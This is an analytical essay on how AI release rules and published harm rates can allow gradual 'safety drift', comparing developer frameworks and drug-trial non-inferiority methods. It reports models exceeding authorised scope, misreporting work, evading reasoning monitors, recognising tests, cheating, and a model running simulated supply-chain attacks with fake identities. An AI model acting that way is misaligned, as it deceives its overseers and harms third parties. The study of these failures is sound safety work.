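The thresholds can change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though the company still used the High and Critical labels for the models it released in November.

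### Harms below the thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the harmful answers a chatbot might give are far less serious. A series of models could become three times as likely to help with fraud without any of them coming near a threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

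OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It still does not cover everyday harms.

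Safety drift is therefore most plausible for these everyday harms. Developers measure many of them and publish the scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but the frameworks include no threshold score that would stop a release.

### When a new model relies on an old assessment

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but not every update. An incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, needs a new assessment only if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. A model that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

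If OpenAI compares each update with the one before it, a series of small increases could cross the threshold without any one of them looking large enough to require a new assessment. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, and OpenAI has assessed a model that scores 50. An update that scores 53 may not count as a significant increase. The next three updates could then score 56, 59 and 62, and the last of these is over the threshold.

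The exemption's wording offers some protection, because it applies to models derived from one that OpenAI has already determined to be below the threshold. If an update never had its own determination, later updates arguably can't qualify by being derived from it, so the fourth update would have to be compared with the original model. The next frontier model also gets the full tests, which limits how long a chain of exempt updates can run.

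The exemption also matters less as models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as High or above in all three areas, so models derived from it cannot use the exemption.

OpenAI, however, expects to reuse safeguards. Its framework anticipates that most releases will need few new ones and little stress-testing beyond what earlier releases had. This resembles the constancy assumption in drug trials, because it relies on earlier test results still holding for the new model. For example, a filter that caught 95% of the old model's harmful answers may catch fewer of the new model's if they are worded differently or spread over a longer conversation.

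### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

Anthropic's gate depends more on judgement than on a fixed pass mark. A regression would count if it changed the company's assessment of the risk. To put an outside check on that assessment, Anthropic in April 2026 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the reports in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

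Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's. It is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards, and version 3.1 added another set of levels to track in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicitly deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the new version an improvement but objected that it still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

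Neither company has published a numerical margin for how much worse a new model may be than its predecessor. They judge whether a new model's risk is acceptable, which is in principle safer than judging whether the risk has grown since the previous model. If assessors held to the same standard every time, small losses in safety could not accumulate beyond it.

But a standard without a number is hard to apply consistently. Suppose the assessors accept a harm rate of 1.0% for one model. When the next model scores 1.2%, they may reasonably find the difference too small to matter, and think the same when its successor scores 1.4%. They would then be applying an unwritten predecessor gate. There is no direct evidence that this has happened at any of the three companies, but their published rules would not prevent it.

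### Comparisons with competitors

Some clauses let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. A predecessor gate, which compares each new model with the previous one, can produce drift even if the company has no competitors.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework objected to this option.

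Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks 90%. OpenAI could go down to 91% and still be more protective. If a third company then released one that blocked 80%, OpenAI could go down to 81%. The condition about overall risk might not prevent these reductions, because people OpenAI turns away could already get the same help elsewhere, and each weakly protected release makes that easier. However, if the competitor's safeguards became stronger than OpenAI's, OpenAI would have to raise its own again.

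The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply its conditions about public announcements and staying ahead of the competitor to these judgements. The group could therefore accept slightly weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the special clause.

Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3 of the policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to make promises Anthropic would not keep in practice, but worried that other companies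 would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, safety policies would drift as well as models, and each company's new policy would look only slightly weaker than the last one published.

### Reference models in the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a formal comparison between models. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter sets fewer requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, mainly by exempting it from evaluation by independent outside experts.

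A new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Its scores on a set of quick capability benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The Code does not give a number for the margin, but "negligible" implies one much smaller than the 10-point margins of antibiotic trials.

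The reference model must have gone through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. Suppose model A had the full assessment and model B got lighter treatment because it resembles A. On a straightforward reading, B cannot be the reference for model C, because B has not had the full assessment. The developer has to compare C with A, which limits drift by keeping the total loss within one margin instead of two.

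The exception for older models is a weak point, since a chain of comparisons could start from a model that never had a full assessment. This weakness probably matters little for the most advanced models, because they are usually more capable than anything on sale before July 2025 and so would fail the benchmark condition.

A full assessment breaks the chain of comparisons but does not require a model to be as safe as the one before. If C is somewhat less safe than A, it can still become a reference if a full assessment finds its risks acceptable. Successive references could therefore become less safe until their risks reach, but do not exceed, the limit of what the developer considers acceptable.

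That limit is again a judgement. In its public summary of how it follows the Code, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to decide this from all the evidence with "appropriate safety margins". These margins make the test stricter, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority trial, which allows a new drug to be somewhat worse than the old one. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, so that uncertainty counts against the model, as it does against a new drug in a well-designed trial.

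### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It did so because of how the model behaved in tests, and not only because of the model's capabilities.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

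News reports described GPT-6.1 Astra's failure both relative to the previous model and against an absolute standard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. OpenAI's own explanation used an absolute standard. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and communicating with users about its work. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that also attributed the decision to the company's safety standards.

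Both accounts can be true. OpenAI has not published its standard for deceptive behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a fixed rate, the previous model's rate, or the reviewers' overall impression of the tests. A rule that a new model may be only slightly worse than its predecessor might also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

The model was worse in some ways, but Jain said that it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that is more persistent in getting past obstacles may also be more likely to get past restrictions, so a developer that picks the version best at finishing tasks may be picking the one most likely to exceed its permission.

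According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release.

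### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI compared them with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI did not use the rejected GPT-6.1 as the reference, so that model's failings did not lower the standard for the next one.

The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

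OpenAI released both models anyway, with stronger safeguards and more monitoring. GPT-6.1 had failed partly because of how it reported its work to users, and GPT-6.2 passed although it was worse than GPT-6 on one aspect of the same behaviour. These results may be consistent, since the second regression may have been much smaller. GPT-6.2's pass still shows that OpenAI allows a new model to do somewhat worse than its predecessor on individual measures, but the company has not said how much worse.

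The overall result may also be less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time while the challenges models face become harder, so similar scores mean safety is declining. His argument resembles Fleming's vancomycin example, in which the old drug had stopped working well. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured harm rate will be too low, and a comparison with a less aware predecessor will favour the new model.

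### How much drift these rules allow

None of the three companies has published a predecessor gate like those in the earlier examples, with a harm rate, a margin and a confidence interval. For the most severe risks, their thresholds and judgements of acceptable risk give some protection against a long decline in safety, as long as the companies do not loosen them. A company that followed them strictly could not justify a dangerous model merely by showing that the last one was almost as dangerous.

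For less severe harms, the published rules allow drift and give no way to calculate its limit. Because they state no margin, a developer can accept a larger loss of safety in one release than in another and still comply with them.

The GPT-6.2 comparison could be one step in such a chain or an isolated trade-off. If OpenAI compares its next model only with GPT-6.2, the baseline will already include the greater tendency to omit obstacles, and another small increase will again look small. Running GPT-6 Astra on the same tests would reveal the combined loss.

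## What published harm rates show across model versions

Developers publish safety scores in system cards, usually with the predecessor's score beside the new model's. Comparing the two is the first way to check whether everyday harms are drifting upward. Most cards give the share of safe answers, so the harm rates below are 100% minus the published score. These rates were measured on forbidden or difficult prompts that the developer picked, and harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use.

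### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 in two main versions. A reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3, and a faster model, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o. In one test reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

| Type of request | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
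|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 1.5% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.8% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The reasoning model was safer than its predecessor in all four categories. The faster model was worse in three and better in one, and its average harm rate rose by just under 0.2 percentage points, from about 4.2% to 4.3%. OpenAI called this close to parity, which is fair for a single release, but ten such increases would bring the average to about 5.9%.

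On a harder set of prompts, modelled on real conversations, gpt-5-main was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests for help with crime but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. It also scored worse in three other categories, including sexual content involving minors, but OpenAI attributed these differences to natural noise because they were not statistically significant. That may be right, but dismissing differences that aren't significant, as the laxer release rule described earlier also does, can miss a real decline if the test is small.

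OpenAI released gpt-5-main anyway and promised improvements. Its researchers read the answers on sexual exploitation and judged them low in severity. On threatening hate speech, OpenAI pointed out that its o4-mini model gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of the prompts, about as many as gpt-5-main. But gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, not o4-mini. D'Agostino and colleagues warned about this kind of comparator in drug trials.

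On other measures, GPT-5 was a large improvement. When OpenAI gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, o3 responded deceptively 47% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 17%.

The next few releases seem to have been about as safe as their predecessors or somewhat safer. According to the website AI Productivity, GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking on standard safety tests and significantly better on non-violent crime and self-harm. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, thought that model's alignment was similar to that of earlier models. But in *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before GPT-6, had a problem with overriding users' restrictions and another with lying.

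GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation of its answers. The success rate of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra's result on one image test, on hate, was worse, but not significantly. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more.

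OpenAI also simulated internal coding work to see how often each model misbehaved. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol over 54,218 tasks. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

If thezvi's reading of its card is right, GPT-5.6 Sol was poor at staying within its permissions, which makes it a weak baseline. Astra had half as many serious flags as Sol, but that doesn't show that Astra is better than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. A release gate that compares each model only with its predecessor has the same weakness after any bad release.

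### Anthropic from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic reports how often its models respond harmlessly to single forbidden requests. The first two rates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The third comes from a review, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, and the last two come from *Section 8*, which summarizes part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

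| Model | Harm rate on single forbidden requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% |

The published harm rate fell to a twelfth of its starting value and then rose almost tenfold, but the test changed over that period. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs, split one category in two and merged two others. If drug requests made up a tenth of the new test and a model gave harmful answers to 15% of them, that alone would raise a harm rate of 0.22% to about 1.7%.

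The 1.4-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss if both models took the revised test. But Mythos belongs to a separate, more capable class of models, so this is not a simple comparison of a model with its successor.

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the harm rate fell from 1.24% to 0.22%, while the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 0.13% to 0.23%. On a million requests of each kind, that would mean about 10,000 fewer harmful answers and 1,000 more unnecessary refusals. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, according to Anthropic. A developer might instead make the opposite trade and accept more harm in return for fewer unnecessary refusals.

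Sonnet 5 was also released with known regressions. It was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly easier to misuse through harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives the model) and prefilling (writing the beginning of the model's answer for it). Anthropic described both regressions as minor.

Anthropic summarised its comparisons of the later Opus models in words. It found that Opus 4.8 generally matched or outperformed Opus 4.7 in areas including harmful requests and child safety. It also reported that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless answers with few unnecessary refusals, and that its behaviour in longer conversations was in line with that of Opus 4.8. These findings are encouraging, but a model could be slightly worse than its predecessor and still be "in line" with it.

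The harm rate also depends on where people use the model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

Anthropic also rates overall alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. The rating reportedly rose from "very low" for Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5. The rise may reflect greater capability rather than worse behavior, since a more capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves. But ratings in words can make drift hard to notice, because each new label may sound only slightly worse than the last.

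### How long one test lasts

OpenAI's harder set of prompts, the Production Benchmarks, dates from 2025. OpenAI still used the name for GPT-6 Astra more than a year later, but the test had changed. For GPT-5, OpenAI checked whether the model's output was unsafe, and for Astra it also judged the model's actions. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that policies, graders and prompts change over time, so readers should generally not compare the card's scores with those in earlier cards.

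Harm rates are therefore safe to compare only within a single card, and each card covers few models. The GPT-5 card mostly compares two generations. The Astra card's chart of safety against unnecessary refusals covers three: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

New tests often measure something useful that the old ones missed. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added tests for conversations with people who may be experiencing psychosis or becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. With GPT-5.4, it used simulated conversations about mental health and graded every message from the model, instead of only the final one as in its standard tests. If a model gives dangerous advice and then corrects itself, the mistake counts only under the newer method.

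The tests that a developer reports can change within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on 7 October 2026, includes a test called Blocker Deception that was not in the Astra card published on 3 September. The GPT-6.2 card, published in November, also includes this test, which probably produced the finding that GPT-6.2 leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra. If so, there is no earlier score to show whether GPT-6 Astra already did this more often than GPT-5.

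A developer can connect an old test to a new one by running the same model on both, as Burgon and colleagues do with medical software. OpenAI did this for Astra in late September, when it changed some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card. But it would have to run older models on the new versions as well to extend the comparison further back.

A predecessor can also change after launch, and OpenAI compares new models with the predecessor's latest version. For example, OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant with a 3 October update, which reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Using the update as the reference would make the next model's test stricter.

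An update that made the older model worse would have the opposite effect. If a model launches with a harm rate of 1.0%, updates raise it to 1.4%, and its successor has a rate of 1.5%, the new card would show an increase of only 0.1 points, although the rate has risen 0.5 points since the older model's launch.

### Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared several versions under the same conditions. In July 2026, AISI published results on cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of text. Cheating meant using a shortcut or doing something the rules prohibited.

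GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, chance could explain the differences. The results would also be consistent with an increase of 5 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show that cheating was stable.

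Another AISI measurement, the time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, shows a clear improvement. Universal jailbreaks get round a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass every system they tested.

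That figure dates from December 2025 and depends on the attacks available then. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that once took hours to break may take much less time with a better tool.

### A sudden rise in simulated attacks

AISI's most worrying comparison concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI gave OpenAI's models a security test in a simulated environment and counted attacks on software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

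In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then made the limits explicit, restricting the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% is unlikely to be noise. Even with 50 runs per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 9 to 37 percentage points.

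Part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than less restraint. GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks partly because it was less able to carry them out. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

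For this test, AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters that OpenAI designed to block such activity, so the 29.2% rate applies to the model alone, not the product people use. The model may also have detected that its environment was simulated, which AISI calls the main limitation of the results. If it did, it might have attacked more readily than it would in the real world, where people could be hurt.

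AISI nevertheless thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. AI agents have already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI test. AISI later examined why a model from another company, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

OpenAI's test of whether its models stay within scope gave the opposite result. The company built it after its agents escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

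Both results can be correct because the tests present different situations. Astra may have become much better at avoiding the kind of failure seen at Hugging Face without becoming equally cautious elsewhere. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI also says that finding kinds of failure that earlier models did not show remains an unsolved problem.

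A predecessor gate based on OpenAI's scope test would have passed Astra easily, but one based on AISI's test would have stopped it under any reasonable margin, because the 22.9-point rise exceeds even the widest margins in antibiotic trials. A single loss this large is not biocreep, which builds up through a series of small losses.

A jump like this can still affect later comparisons. A successor that attacks in 30% of runs would look almost unchanged from Astra, which is now in use, although GPT-5.5 completed no attacks.

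### How a score can improve when safety does not

Changes to the test violate the constancy assumption, as changes in patients do in simulated drug trials. Other problems can distort a comparison even when two models answer the same prompts on the same day.

Some tests favour the new model because developers built them from older models' mistakes. One jailbreak test in the Astra card uses prompts from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are therefore expected.

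Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 200 of 10,000 prompts, with 100 of those prompts in common. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 200 failures, the old model fails on all of them and the new one fails on 100. The new model looks twice as safe, although the two are equally safe on the full set. Astra also improved in a test where the attacker adjusts to each model's answers, which is stronger evidence.

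Saturation, meaning that recent models score close to perfect, also makes it hard to tell whether harm rates have changed. At a harm rate of 0.22%, a model gives about two harmful answers to 1,000 forbidden requests. If its successor gives four, the harm rate may have doubled, or the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its original test of forbidden requests because of saturation, and later dropped two tests of prompt injection for the same reason. Harder tests solve this problem, but their scores can't be compared directly with those from the tests they replace.

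Automated graders add their own errors. OpenAI uses language models to grade answers, and in a check of factual accuracy for GPT-5, human reviewers agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. Graders for forbidden content may be more accurate, but small errors matter when harm is rare. If 0.22% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful, the wrongly marked answers will outnumber the harmful ones by more than two to one. A developer who corrected this fault between releases would see the measured harm rate fall sharply even if the model had not changed.

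The grader may also come from the same model family as the model it grades. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objected that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. If the grader and the model share a blind spot, the grader could miss the same harm in every version.

A grader may become less effective even if nobody changes it. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on this reasoning would miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain some of the fall from 73 to 34 serious flags. This would explain the whole fall only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol.

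Test recognition can have a larger effect. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the dangerous requests it does not identify as tests and 0.5% of those it does. If it identifies 20% of the test prompts as tests, its measured harm rate is 1.7%. If its successor behaves the same way but identifies 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.8%. Even if the successor's harm rate on requests it does not identify as tests doubled to 4%, its measured rate would be 1.2%, and it would still look safer than the older model.

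Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had identified the institute by name while running in an isolated test environment. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without saying so. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness. OpenAI's measure covers only what a model writes in its reasoning, so it can't count cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

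### Drift or improvement

The evidence suggests that newer models handle forbidden requests better. In most comparisons between a model and its predecessor, the newer one did better or about the same, and the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak supports this. There were regressions in gpt-5-main and Sonnet 5, but there is no sign of the same harm getting worse release after release on an unchanged test.

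The evidence is more mixed for agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. AISI's harm rates rise across three models, but in large jumps on one kind of task, and OpenAI's test shows a fall between the last two.

Published harm rates neither show nor rule out slow drift. A rise of 0.2 points per release, as in the earlier example, would be easy to miss when a new category of prompts can change the harm rate by more than a point. Developers could find such a rise only by testing models many releases apart on the same prompts, with the same grader.

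## Comparing every release with a fixed reference

A developer can look for slow drift by keeping one earlier model as a fixed reference and testing every later candidate against it on the same prompts. The developer can also use this comparison as the release rule.

### One margin in total

In the running example, the first model has a harm rate of 1.0%, the margin is 0.2 percentage points and ten releases follow. A predecessor gate allows a harm rate of up to 3.0% by the tenth release, even if every verdict is correct. If every candidate must be less than 0.2 points worse than the first model, each release k satisfies

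p_k < p₀ + M,

so the limit is 1.2% for the tenth release and for the hundredth. The test costs no more than before, about 39,000 prompts per model.

The difference is also large when verdicts are sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, the developer submitted ten candidates in turn, each 0.1 percentage points worse than the model in service. Under the predecessor gate, the harm rate ended near 1.28% with 39,000 prompts per model and near 1.87% with 195,000. If each candidate is instead compared with the first model, one will probably pass and raise the rate to 1.1%. The next would have a rate of 1.2%, which is worse than the first model by the full margin, so it has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The harm rate ends near 1.11% with the smaller test and 1.12% with the larger one, so running more prompts barely raises it.

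Repeated submissions are still a problem. A developer who submits ten candidates, each with a harm rate of 1.2%, has a 22% chance of having at least one pass, unless an error budget like the one for medical software covers all ten tests.

A fixed reference also doesn't protect improvements. If the developer gets the harm rate down to 0.6%, later releases can have rates of almost 1.2% again and still pass. Simulated medical software got worse in this way when the first version was weak.

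### Protecting improvements

A best-so-far reference is the safest version accepted to date, and only a model shown to be safer can replace it. Each improvement then lowers the limit on risk for later models.

The table compares the three rules on one invented series of ten candidates, with harm rates of 0.9%, 0.7%, 0.6%, 0.75%, 0.9%, 1.05%, 1.15%, 1.3%, 1.45% and 1.6%. It assumes every verdict is correct.

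| Reference | Limit for the last candidate | Candidates accepted | Final harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 1.65% | 10 | 1.6% |
| First model | 1.2% | 7 | 1.15% |
| Best so far | 0.8% | 4 | 0.75% |

The predecessor gate accepts every candidate because no step is larger than 0.15 points. The best-so-far gate moves its reference to the third candidate, at 0.6%, and blocks every candidate from the fifth onward.

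When a developer measures only one harm rate, comparing a candidate with the safest earlier version sets the same limit as comparing it with every earlier version. But different versions may be safest for different kinds of harm, so a developer that measures several kinds may have to keep more than one version.

Small improvements are hard to prove. With 39,000 prompts per model, a candidate at 0.9% has only about a 30% chance of testing as significantly safer than a reference at 1.0%. But the reference stays the same until a model tests as significantly safer, so small gains across releases add up. If later releases bring the rate down to 0.7%, the same test will detect the improvement more than 99% of the time.

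The margin should also shrink as the reference improves. A margin of 0.2 percentage points is a fifth of a 1.0% harm rate, but it would let a 0.1% rate triple. A relative margin of 20% made the predecessor gate looser over time, but it makes this one stricter because the reference can only get safer. The test must grow as the harm rate falls, and at 0.1%, a 20% margin requires about 390,000 prompts per model, ten times as many as at 1.0%.

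### When the best score was luck

The best model's score often overstates how good the model is. Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues (2011), in *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials*, call this "random high" bias. Their example is erlotinib, a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer. Of the many drugs researchers had tried in combination with gemcitabine, the standard treatment, erlotinib gave the best result, although its benefit was modest. Some of that benefit was probably luck, so a trial that used erlotinib as the active control would start from an overestimate of the drug's effect.

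The same thing happens with harm rates. If ten models all have a true rate of 1.0% and each answers 39,000 prompts, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.92% on average. If a developer adopts that score as the reference, a candidate just as safe as the ten would pass a little under 40% of the time instead of 80%.

In drug trials, as in the simulations, this kind of luck usually makes the test easier instead. FDA has a partial remedy when similar drugs vary in effect: researchers can calculate the average effect of the whole class, then use the drug with the largest estimated effect as the control. A lucky result may still affect which drug they choose, but it has much less influence on the margin. FDA also wants them to include trials in which the control failed, since leaving these out would exaggerate its effect.

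An AI developer can remove most of the bias by rerunning the reference model on fresh prompts at every gate, instead of relying on its old score.

A worse model can also become the reference by chance. If the reference's true rate is 1.0% and a candidate's is 1.1%, the candidate will get the lower score about 9% of the time with 39,000 prompts per model. A rule that keeps whichever model scores lower would then make the candidate the reference and raise the limit for later releases. If the candidate must be significantly safer to replace the reference, the chance of this mistake falls to about one in 2,300.

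### How medicine ties a chain to placebo

Drug researchers often cannot keep using the first treatment as the control, because better ones have replaced it. They can still use the margin to tie each trial to the start of the chain. FDA's 2016 guidance defines M1 as the control's entire effect over placebo, which is the upper limit on the margin, and M2 as the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept.

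FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, shows how this works. The control was an older drug, streptokinase, which had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in placebo-controlled trials, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. FDA used the lower limit, so M1 was 2.1 points. It then decided that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and FDA approved reteplase.

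If the next company had tested its drug against reteplase with the same margin of 1.05 points, two losses could have used up the whole 2.1 points. If it had recalculated the margin as half the benefit that reteplase was sure to have kept, the second loss could have been at most 0.525 points. The third drug would still have been better than a placebo, but it might have kept only a quarter of streptokinase's benefit. Going back to streptokinase as the control would have guaranteed that the drug kept at least half of that benefit.

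The FDA's advice on choosing a control makes such chains less likely. The control must have a well-defined effect, and the most obvious choice is a drug that researchers have tested against a placebo. A drug approved only on the basis of a non-inferiority trial lacks such a test.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, uses the same method. In its example, the control improves a score by 13 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval from 10 to 16. The largest permissible margin is 10, and a margin of 4 would keep at least 60% of the benefit.

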